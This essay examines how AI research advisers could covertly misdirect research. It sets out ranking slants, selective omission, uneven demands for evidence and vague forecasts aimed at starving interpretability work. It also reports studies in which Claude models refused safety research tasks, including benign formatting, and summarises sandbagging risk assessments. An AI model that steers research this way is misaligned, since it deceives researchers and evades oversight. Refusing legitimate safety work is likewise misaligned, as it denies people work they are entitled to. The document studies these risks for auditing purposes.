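# Auditing an AI's advice on which research directions are worth pursuing

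## How can research advice mislead without containing an error?

Prioritization advice recommends which research directions should get time, money or computing power. Scientists have long taken such advice from supervisors, reviewers and funding panels, and now also take it from AI systems. These are mostly large language models and "agents" built on them, which can search papers, run code and carry out tasks with many steps. Such advice is harder to prove wrong than a calculation, because for most pairs of research projects, a sensible person could defend preferring either. An adviser could therefore deliberately deprive a line of research of resources by ranking it low, without saying anything false, and would look much like an adviser that makes honest mistakes.

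AI systems already advise on which research directions to pursue. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a group of cooperating agents that generate, criticize and rank hypotheses. One agent runs an "idea tournament" to rank them, in which it compares hypotheses in pairs, stages debates between them and scores them with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Google DeepMind reports that the system can explore thousands of directions, and that Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US National Laboratories have previewed a version for organizations.

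*When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) gives examples of AI advice guiding lab experiments. Co-Scientist proposed compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and researchers tested some of them in four lines of cancer cells, with mixed results. Another system, Robin, helped with research on an eye disease. After initial experiments, it recommended sequencing the RNA of cells that the researchers had treated with a particular compound, and the sequencing identified a gene worth investigating. With Co-Scientist, people set the goal and decide which proposals to test, so its advice affects the research only through their decisions.

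Most scientists have plenty of ideas but find it hard to know which to pursue, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). In *TASTE*, a test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out that some proposals are far more important or tractable than others, and that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time or resources. AI is also widely used for research in general. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzes 207,000 research sessions, which cover many tasks besides choosing a direction.

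### Misdirection, error, flattery and bias

Strategic misdirection is advice chosen to steer research away from what the adviser believes would serve the person asking. Honest error is advice that turns out to be wrong even though the adviser reported what it believed. Both can lead to the same recommendation and the same year of wasted work.

Baig and colleagues note that detecting deception depends on accurately attributing beliefs and intentions to models, which is difficult. Here, it is enough to say that a model believes project A is better if it would rate A higher whenever nothing about the situation gave it a reason to slant its answer. This definition assumes nothing about inner experience.

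Sycophancy, or flattering the user, also makes advice differ from what the adviser actually thinks, but it shifts the advice toward the listener's views. A sycophantic adviser praises a method to its supporters and criticizes it to its critics. An adviser engaged in misdirection pushes everyone in the same direction, though a careful one might push less hard on people likely to notice.

A bias picked up in training is harder to classify. If the training text held thousands of papers announcing new benchmarks and very few on some younger method, the model might overrate benchmarks. Its advice would then be consistently skewed, as it would be with misdirection, but it would still match the model's own assessment. By the definitions above, this is systematic honest error. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) makes a similar distinction for people in *Experts*, where he notes that an interest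 can give an expert a reason to lie or can distort an opinion the expert sincerely holds. Training might also reward a model for steering people away from a topic it never rated as promising, and it is unclear whether "misdirection" is the right word for that.

A laboratory that spends a year on a poor research direction loses that year whether the AI that recommended it was sincerely biased or steering on purpose. The distinction matters more to the auditor testing the AI, because a sincere bias is still present during a test, while an AI that steers on purpose may do so only where it expects no check.

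### Seven choices out of fifty

Take an invented laboratory that works on the safety of AI systems. About 50 times a year it has to choose between two research directions, and each time it asks an AI adviser which to pursue. In 7 of the 50 choices, one of the options belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. The adviser wants interpretability neglected, perhaps because better tools of that kind would make models like itself easier to inspect. In the other 43 choices it has no stake and gives its best judgment. (Whether present models have any such aims is a separate question, for experiments to settle.)

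The adviser has to slant at most seven recommendations a year, and probably fewer, because in some of those cases its honest assessment will favor the rival project anyway.

In one example, two researchers have six months either to build a detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs that it is concealing something, or to write a larger set of test questions. The adviser itself thinks the detector is the better choice.

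The simplest way to mislead them is through ranking. The adviser writes that the options are close and that it leans slightly toward the test questions. Nobody can call this false, because experienced people often disagree about such pairs. Baig and colleagues had AI safety researchers score proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence. Even on the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that human researchers agree with the labels only 77% of the time. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed on 60%, where chance would give 50%. The labels record preferences, not results, so the model may have been right in some of those disagreements. But if a strong model disagrees with the researchers on four pairs in ten, a few dishonest verdicts a year would be hard to detect.

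Advice can mislead even more easily when it relies on rankings built from many small comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, a 35-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of the time. A judge that decided otherwise even debates 55 to 45 against interpretability would lower each interpretability project's rating by about 35 points. In a crowded field, that could keep a project off the short list a person reads, and no single debate would look odd.

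**Leaving an option out** misleads the laboratory at an earlier stage. Suppose there is a cheaper version of the detector, which one researcher could try on a small model in six weeks. If the adviser knows this but doesn't mention it, the laboratory will compare the test questions only with the expensive version. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, list "selective omission" among the ways a model might sabotage research. They define it as strategically excluding important findings or failure modes while presenting the result as complete, and they call it insidious because the model never lies outright. One sign they give is that follow-up questions bring out information the model had but did not report. This sign appears only if someone asks, and it doesn't show whether the model withheld the point deliberately or didn't think of it the first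 time, as often happens with honest advisers.

The adviser can also mention every option but **argue for some more thoroughly than others**. The test questions get a page, with a work plan, answers to the likely objections, and a suggestion for where to publish. The detector gets three accurate sentences, one of them about a known difficulty. A reader will naturally assume that the project with the more developed case is the better one. Kumarage and colleagues describe a similar pattern in which a model reports all the data but emphasizes the favorable results. Their broader category of "information control" covers shaping people's decisions through curation and emphasis, without fabrication. The uneven effort may again have an innocent explanation, since a model may write more about test questions because it has read more about them.

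**Uneven demands for evidence** are probably the hardest of these to object to, because each demand is reasonable on its own. The adviser says the laboratory should not commit to the detector until someone has replicated the underlying result on a large model, but it accepts one encouraging pilot for the test questions. Google DeepMind describes a tension between wanting hypotheses that are well grounded in the literature and wanting new ones. Agents tuned for caution tend to stay close to what is already known, while agents tuned for originality are wrong more often. An adviser can therefore appeal to caution when judging interpretability work and to originality when judging other work. The inconsistency shows up only when someone compares several recommendations, and a laboratory making one decision a week has little reason to do that.

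Last, advice can mislead through **vague forecasts**. "The detector could take a while to become usable" discourages the researchers, but it wouldn't be wrong even if the detector worked within four months, because "could" allows for that. An auditor could collect more specific forecasts, such as "there is a 20% chance of a usable detector within six months", and score them together.

Vagueness can also hurt the adviser, at least in one economic model. *Vague lies and lax standards of proof* models a seller who gives biased advice and a court that presumes no bias and convicts only if the evidence against that presumption is statistically significant. Adding noise to the advice makes conviction less likely but raises the fine if the seller is convicted, because the fine grows with the estimated bias and, when noise is high, only a large estimate is statistically significant. The expected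 fine is therefore U-shaped in the amount of noise, and for a given bias the seller does best with a moderate amount. If research advice works similarly, an auditor should expect a misleading adviser to be somewhat vague but not extremely so. The analogy is loose because a laboratory that catches its adviser can stop using it but has no schedule of fines.

The adviser could combine several methods over time. It could drop a minor option in March, ask for one more replication in May and write a lukewarm paragraph in September. Advice is very easy to split into innocuous-looking steps, and Kumarage and colleagues list splitting an action like this among the ways a model might evade monitoring.

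### Why the laboratory cannot simply check

The laboratory's researchers can read the advice critically and will catch invented citations and bad arithmetic, but the cases above contain no such errors. The researchers would need to check the comparison between the two projects, which would require knowing how both would have gone.

Occasionally, researchers test both the options an AI recommends and the alternatives. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. According to Google DeepMind, Peltz chose two candidates based on the literature and long experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. According to Thakur, the researchers assessed 25 drugs in all, in small laboratory-grown models of liver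 tissue. Drugs in a dish are easy to test side by side. But when two six-month projects need the same two researchers, the one they reject is usually never done, so no one learns how it would have turned out.

In 2024, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave Co-Scientist a problem and received five ranked explanations. The top one matched the hypothesis that his team had spent most of a decade working to prove and had not yet published. Penadés could judge the answer immediately only because his team had already done the research, which someone who needs the advice would not have done.

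In some fields, checking an idea is slow. Google DeepMind argues that agents have made conjectures abundant and relatively easy to produce, while testing them still takes a long time because cells must grow and reactions must finish. This is the developer's own account, but it has little reason to exaggerate this problem. As the number of ideas per available experiment grows, researchers rely more on whoever ranks the ideas.

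Economists call products with this problem *credence goods*, meaning that the buyer cannot readily judge their quality even after buying them. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding to an earlier classification by Phillip Nelson. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate Nelson's categories with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which a buyer can judge on drinking it. After a car repair, however, the owner can tell that the car runs again but still does not know whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

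Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) argue in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the core problem is that customers do not know what quality of service they need. A dishonest expert can then provide too little, provide too much, or charge for work that was never done. One folk remedy for some of this is to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. This proves that the mechanic changed the part, and a customer who can read the damage also learns whether it needed changing.

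Research advice is a credence good: even after following it, a laboratory knows which project it ran but can't tell whether that was the project it needed. If an AI recommends writing test questions instead of building a detector, and the questions lead to a decent paper, nobody complains, and the laboratory has no detector to compare them with.

The usual protections do not carry over well either. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market can keep experts honest under certain conditions, among them that customers can verify which treatment they received or that the expert is liable for an inadequate one. Experts then commit to prices that leave them nothing to gain from fraud. But if an adviser cares which research area gets neglected, prices cannot remove its stake in the advice.

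Their survey cites a Swiss finding that is encouraging for auditors: the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than physicians and their families were. No patient could have noticed this from a single operation; it took a comparison between informed and uninformed patients. The gap does not prove fraud, since physicians may differ from other patients in health or in their taste for surgery, and later field experiments on credence goods control for such differences better. But it does show that comparing many purchases can provide evidence about a good that buyers cannot judge from any single purchase. To compare its own research choices this way, a laboratory would need a written record of which ones the AI influenced.

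### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Philosophers have examined the same difficulty from the perspective of the person receiving advice. Goldman asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other while remaining a novice. Experts' arguments rest largely on what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess, rather than *exoteric* statements, which a novice can check.

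The laboratory's researchers are not complete novices. Goldman separately discusses how one scientist appraises another, where the appraiser can start from their own opinions about the subject. The researchers can do that for some of the fifty choices, but they are most likely to ask for advice, and to follow it, where their own opinions are weakest.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice might use:

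- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

An auditor of research advice also has to weigh these kinds of evidence, and each applies somewhat differently to an AI adviser.

On Goldman's account, arguments can help a novice indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point and the other has no reply, that is some evidence that the first has superior expertise, even for a listener who cannot follow the details. Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth answers, because coached witnesses can give them too. The problem is worse with a single AI adviser, which is fluent in any case. It writes both the case for the detector and the case for the test questions, so it can let one of them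 lose.

Agreement from others is further evidence only if their opinions add information. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Bayesian updating makes this precise by weighing evidence by how much more likely it is if a claim is true than if it is false. Let the claim be that the test questions are the better project, and suppose one adviser endorses it 70% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. The endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, which raises the probability from 50% to about 64%. Suppose a second adviser echoes the first one's endorsement nine times in ten, whether the claim is true or false. The joint factor is (0.7 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.9), which is still 1.75, so the second endorsement adds no evidence. If the second adviser were equally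 reliable and its errors were independent of the first's, both when the claim is true and when it is false, two endorsements would give a factor of about 3.1 and a probability of about 75%.

Goldman requires that the second expert be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument, that non-independent opinions add no weight, does not hold in general, and that the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is sound when the second expert simply repeats whatever the first says, but how close two commercial language models come to that case has to be measured.

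Third parties judge a human expert mostly by degrees, positions and reputation, and a model by evaluations such as TASTE. A good score would show that a model can judge proposals the way experienced researchers do, but not that it applies the same judgment in the seven choices where it has a stake. A biased adviser would need the same skill to know which projects to steer people away from.

Goldman says that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out about, and that they can be revealing. He cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who found that 38% of published studies of new cancer drugs with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An auditor can look up a human expert's funding, but a model has no such funding to trace, and the auditor is still trying to find out what the model wants,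 if anything. The auditor can still guess which research a model might have a stake in, and an obvious place to look first is research that makes AI systems easier to inspect or correct.

That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source. A novice seems unable to tell whether an expert's past answers were right, but Goldman points out that a statement novices can't check now may become checkable later. Ordinary people today can't check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day can. An expert who is repeatedly right about such predictions earns the trust of people who could never have made them.

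A laboratory can check some research forecasts by waiting. If the adviser says that the test questions will give a usable result within a year, the laboratory will know by then whether the forecast was right. But the recommendation depended on the claim that the detector would have done worse, and nobody can check that claim unless somebody builds the detector too.

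## Do AI systems try to steer research?

The adviser in the invented laboratory wanted interpretability neglected, but that was a premise of the example. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models have such preferences and act on them covertly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran one of the more direct experiments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put four models in the role of research assistant at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often openly refused to do the work.

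### Four models as research assistants

The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The research was simulated. A separate AI model, the evaluator, played the human user and made up the output of every tool the assistant used. The simulation ran on Petri, an open-source program for such tests. Petri alone often produced unconvincing situations, with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, so Souly and colleagues redesigned the setting to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, as Anthropic's staff might use it.

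Each scenario combined settings of four factors:

- **Research motivation**, or what the work was for. Some goals bore on safety, such as weakening a model's self-preservation, stopping it from whistle-blowing on false alarms, or changing its views on an issue. Others were ordinary, such as better mathematics.
- **Research activity**, such as writing training data, summarizing experiments on several versions of a model, or choosing a monitor to flag suspicious traffic.
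- **Threat of replacement**, meaning that the model under study was the assistant itself and not some other model.
- **Autonomy**, meaning that the assistant worked alone and not with a user.

In every scenario, the assistant could do the job badly in a way that left the model under study less changed or closer to the assistant's own values. Two of the activities, writing a summary and choosing a monitor, are close to giving advice because a researcher who asks for either will probably act on it. But the assistant was never asked which of two projects a researcher should work on for the next six months, so the results apply to prioritization advice only by analogy.

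An AI judge flagged a small share of the sessions as sabotage. People then read some of the flagged sessions and found only false alarms. In most of them, the assistant had done something suboptimal and given a reasonable justification. Souly and colleagues can't completely rule out sabotage, but their best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

Their guess is sensible, but misdirection in the invented laboratory would also look like a suboptimal choice with a reasonable justification. They found it hard to tune the judge without a confirmed case of sabotage, so it is unclear how much the judge would miss.

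### What the models refused to do

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 refused often, Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The purpose of the research mattered most. The first two models refused safety-related goals far more often than ordinary ones, while removing the threat of replacement made no overall difference.

They gave several reasons. Sometimes they objected to the research itself, arguing that self-preservation is valid in certain circumstances or that models should be able to blow the whistle when they think it appropriate. Sometimes they said that a model should not take part in its own training without proper human approval, or that the task was too broad and would affect products in use.

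These models disfavor some research topics that matter for keeping AI systems under control. An auditor who suspects that a model has a stake in interpretability research should consider whether it also has a stake in research on self-preservation, whistle-blowing and its own training.

It is less clear that the models were protecting themselves. If they were, the threat of replacement should have affected their behavior, but it didn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an assistant could also see a different model as its future replacement. A developer might welcome some of the objections, such as the demand for human approval.

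The refusal rates are also weak evidence about safety research in general. Souly and colleagues picked the safety-related goals after seeing what provoked unusual behavior in Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of the Opus 4.5 preview. That probably raised the rates for those two models and makes the comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 somewhat unfair. The evaluator also had instructions to look for misalignment and sometimes made harmless tasks sound worse. For example, it turned a task about improving mathematics into one about training models to solve students' homework rather than teach them.

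The behavior does occur outside the tests, though. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help the Institute's researchers format text because it described these scenarios. In another project, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help until the researcher wrote a file explaining why the work was important. The early version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

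A researcher who is openly refused help knows it is missing and can get it elsewhere, so the refusal doesn't misdirect them. But when a researcher asks only for an opinion, the model has nothing to refuse, and the preference behind a refusal could show up as a middling ranking instead. Some of the models that declined a task offered to give recommendations instead. A researcher who accepted would know that the advice came from a model that had just objected to the project, but one who had asked only for advice might not know about the objection.

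### How much does a clean result count for?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Across all the scenarios, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively. GPT-5 never did, but Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning, so this is little evidence that it didn't suspect a test. Mentioning a possible test also doesn't show that a model firmly believed it was in one. Models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later reasoned as if everything were real.

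Souly and colleagues also asked the Claude models directly which of two transcripts came from a test. When the task was ordinary coding, the models could barely tell the simulation from the Institute's real Claude Code sessions, and the best model was right 62% of the time. They recognized the sabotage scenarios more easily, often because the stakes seemed high. Better simulation cannot fully fix this, because the models can recognize the test from the task itself. But if real high-stakes work would make a model equally suspicious, its behavior in the test may still be a fair guide to its behavior in that work.

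Running more tests helps detect only some kinds of sabotage. If a model sabotaged one task in a hundred at random, 300 independent tasks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one case. But a model that held back whenever it thought someone might be checking might sabotage none of 30,000 test tasks. Souly and colleagues list this problem among their limitations.

Suppose an auditor initially puts the chance that a model would slant its work on safety research at 10%, and suppose an honest model always passes the tests. If a model that slants its work would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the auditor's estimate to about 1%. If it would pass 80% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 8%. These numbers are made up. Nobody knows the real pass rate for a model that slants its work, and the dispute over tests like this is largely about that rate.

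Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe other simulations on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. In these, frontier models acting as autonomous agents in high-stakes scenarios secretly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. Mislabeling is similar to slanted advice because a person or system later relies on the label. These case studies show that such behavior can happen, but not how common it is. Experiments that instruct a model to undermine research mostly measure whether it can do so unnoticed, not whether it would choose to.

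All four of the Institute's models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. For some of those, the most detailed public assessments come from their developer.

### Anthropic on deliberate underperformance

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe through sabotage by the model "very low but not negligible", and described eight pathways to such a catastrophe. The first is "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research, in which a model deliberately does poor work where good work might lead to its own disempowerment. Anthropic's examples include buggy code, fake data, needlessly slow experiments, and "proposing and exploring unpromising paths". A model could easily do the last of these by giving bad advice on which research to prioritize.

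In its alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits for dangerous goals, Anthropic found no reason to think Opus 4.6 would do this often. It considers this finding a strong mitigating factor and the other three factors weak.

One protection is that people still take part in every critical stage of the research. Anthropic estimated that selective sandbagging would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard, and expected this protection to weaken as it automated more of the work. A fourfold delay would still turn the invented laboratory's six-month detector into a two-year project. The estimate also covers only experiments that someone has already decided to run, not those an adviser has talked people out of.

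Anthropic thinks it fairly likely that a model that regularly sandbagged would discuss it in its written reasoning often enough for people or automated monitors to notice. The exception is when both the motive and the method are obvious from the context. The model might then underperform without reasoning about it, which would leave nothing for a monitor to find. Ranking one project slightly below another surely falls under this exception, since it takes no planning.

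The last weak factor is training. Anthropic rewards its models for good performance on many coding and machine-learning tasks, which discourages sandbagging on those tasks and on similar ones whose results someone can check. Anthropic expects some of this effect to carry over to experimental safety research, although it did not train directly on safety tasks. The effect is presumably weaker for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was right.

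Anthropic is not confident that comparing a model's work on safety with its work in other research areas would currently reveal sandbagging. Research areas differ a lot in difficulty and infrastructure, so a model could do worse in one of them without sandbagging. An auditor who compares a model's advice across topics has the same problem, and would do better to vary one factor at a time.

Anthropic's second pathway is targeted sabotage, meaning a few well-chosen actions such as tampering with an important experiment. Anthropic rates monitoring as a moderate protection against this, partly because researchers can usually watch the model's actions as they work with it. But it expects monitoring to be less effective for "suggesting hypotheses and interpreting results". Choosing between research directions is closely related to suggesting hypotheses.

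Misleading prioritization advice fits neither the diffuse sandbagging pathway nor the targeted sabotage pathway well. Anthropic assumes that diffuse sandbagging must be frequent to do catastrophic damage, and that targeted sabotage must be complex. Frequent sabotage would suggest a consistent goal, which the alignment assessment should have revealed, and complex sabotage gives the model many chances to make a mistake. When sabotage is neither frequent nor complex, Anthropic says, the case for low risk depends more on monitoring and similar measures. The invented adviser slants at most seven recommendations a year, each with one mildly discouraging sentence. The case for low risk would therefore depend mostly on monitoring, which Anthropic expects to be less effective in this part of research.

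Anthropic partly guards against this by trying not to depend too heavily on any one result or line of research, which reduces the loss from any single bad recommendation. It also investigates findings more closely as it comes to rely on them. But closer investigation doesn't help a project that keeps ending up at the bottom of the list, because the project is never run and produces no findings to investigate.

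METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed a standalone and nearly identical version of Anthropic's sabotage assessment in March. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that models can recognize tests. This is again the problem of the unknown pass rate, and it affects the only factor that Anthropic had rated strong for diffuse sandbagging. METR also thought that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against dramatic misbehavior, but it provides almost no evidence about slanted research advice, which would not cause an incident in a few weeks, or perhaps ever.

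### What changed by August

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) kept diffuse sandbagging as the first pathway. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2, lists much the same pathways but changes the argument around them. Anthropic now separates misalignment it has already observed from misalignment it may have missed, and considers whether the missed misalignment would appear everywhere or only in certain contexts.

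Much of the new argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. If so, Anthropic can treat the absence of observed plotting as evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that it may underestimate both these capabilities and how often models recognize tests.

Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably attempt most reversible kinds of harm from internal use more than once. It expects that some attempts would occur where monitors are looking, and that it would catch at least one and could then fix the problem. It explicitly excludes diffuse sandbagging from this argument. It argues separately that harm from diffuse sandbagging is likely to be mitigated, because sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and might still be discovered. The exclusion seems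 right, because a monitor could read every slanted recommendation the invented adviser wrote without recognizing any of them as an attempt to cause harm.

Anthropic also raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Those incidents are a reason to worry about the models in general, but not evidence that the models slant research advice.

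In October, three METR researchers assessed the new argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process.

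Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

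Agreement on a low rating is less reassuring for research advice than it might sound. Limited capabilities make it hard for a model to steal its weights or run a hidden copy for months, but they do much less to stop it from ranking a project third instead of first. Anthropic itself describes the individual acts of diffuse sandbagging as simple.

Human involvement may also have declined since February. In May, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays several complaints from the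 critic Nathan Calvin, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business. He may well be right, but human involvement was one of the February safeguards, and Anthropic already rated it weak.

### Pleasing the grader

Advice can also go wrong because of what training rewarded, even if the model has no aim for the future of research. Much recent training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model trained this way might learn to pursue the score itself. Researchers could test for this by teaching a model that its grader rewards one kind of answer and its users want another, then seeing which kind it gives. Repeating the test on versions from different stages of training would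 show whether the tendency grows.

If graders of research plans tend to reward detailed schedules and familiar methods, a model could learn to recommend the test questions, which are easy to schedule, even if it would rate the detector higher when no score was at stake. It would be doing this to get a high score, not to influence whether anyone built the detector.

Such advice isn't honest error, because it differs from what the model believes, but it isn't quite strategic misdirection either, because the model isn't trying to steer research. Unlike sycophancy, it may flatter someone who isn't in the conversation. The skew would probably affect any of the laboratory's fifty choices where the graders' taste and the laboratory's interests diverge, not only the seven that involve interpretability, which might make it easier for an auditor to spot. But if the auditor's test looks like grading,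 the model may give the answer it expects the auditor to reward.

### Sabotage or poor work?

Some researchers think the focus on deliberate sabotage is a mistake. John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that AI-assisted safety research is more likely to fail through work that looks right but isn't, which can happen without any scheming. People ask a capable model for help with a problem they do not understand well, it gives them a plausible answer, and they cannot see what is wrong with it.

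Much of the evidence fits this view. The sessions that the Institute's AI judge flagged as apparent sabotage seem to have been misunderstandings. Anthropic's own description of the threat includes innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Arithmetic also supports this view. If an honest adviser picked the better project 60% of the time, it would get 20 of the laboratory's 50 choices wrong, while an adviser with perfect judgment and a hidden aim would get at most 7 wrong.

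But the honest adviser would misjudge only about three of the seven interpretability choices, sometimes in favor of the work and sometimes against it, so the laboratory would still do some interpretability research. The steering adviser could end that research altogether while giving better advice than the honest adviser on everything else. Its seven bad choices could then matter more than the honest adviser's twenty, particularly if the neglected research would have exposed the steering.

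In current models, poor work still looks like a much more common problem than steering. None of these tests caught a model covertly slanting a choice between research projects, though none looked for exactly that. Steering could account for more of the bad advice as models improve, because better judgment reduces honest mistakes but doesn't remove a hidden preference. A laboratory that blames bad advice on poor judgment will probably switch to a stronger model, which may steer more skillfully if steering was the real problem.

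## How long a track record would expose a biased adviser?

A laboratory could try to detect a biased adviser by recording each recommendation and later checking which project did better. Biased advice should be wrong more often than the adviser's best judgment would be. But honest advisers are often wrong too, so the auditor first needs to know how often an honest adviser picks the better of two projects. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people and language models predict which of two research ideas will work.

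### How often is honest advice right?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could tell, without seeing the results, which of two competing methods had won on most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, in a paper. The methods might be two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. Both came from the same AI conference paper, so that differences in setup between papers would not decide the winner. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after the model's training data ended.

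Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. This system was right on 77% of the test pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 was right on about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order.

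They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Five of them judged each of 45 harder pairs in their own specialty, spending about nine minutes per pair. The panels' majority votes were right on 48.9% of the pairs, compared with 64.4% for the system. The best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, reached 60.0%. Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, close to the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

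The system might have succeeded by using superficial cues. Few authors publish a new method that loses to an old one, for example, so always choosing the newer method might work well. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Accuracy also held up when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other cues and kept 289 that they could test. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when a cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. Accuracy fell below 62% for 34 cues, typically ones about how complex or specialized an idea was.

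The system therefore performs better than its cues alone would, but it still relies on some of them. An honest adviser that overrates complicated methods will do badly in areas where simple methods win, and an auditor could mistake its record there for steering.

The last test used unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours on each of 35 ideas for prompting language models, about half from an AI and half from human experts. Of the 33 comparisons with a clear winner, the system got 63.6% right.

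Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on most of them. It was right on 77.1% of the 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. They also counted an answer as right only if the model gave it in both orders. A model that guesses at random each time scores only 25% under that rule, so these figures somewhat understate how often a laboratory that asks once would get the right answer.

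The small model did much worse outside its own field. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. A version trained to reason before answering scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set, but its reasons had often shrunk to remarks about one idea being "more recent", for example, even when the descriptions contained no dates.

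Newer models do better without special training, at least on small machine-learning problems. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) gave three leading models pairs of candidate solutions written by an AI agent, and each model picked the more promising one 65% to 67% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79% when an agent could first run five minutes of pilot experiments, and to 84% with four hours. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a proposed change would raise or lower a score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 82% of the ideas and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 76%. The study ran each idea only once, so some of the apparent errors may be noise in the experiments.

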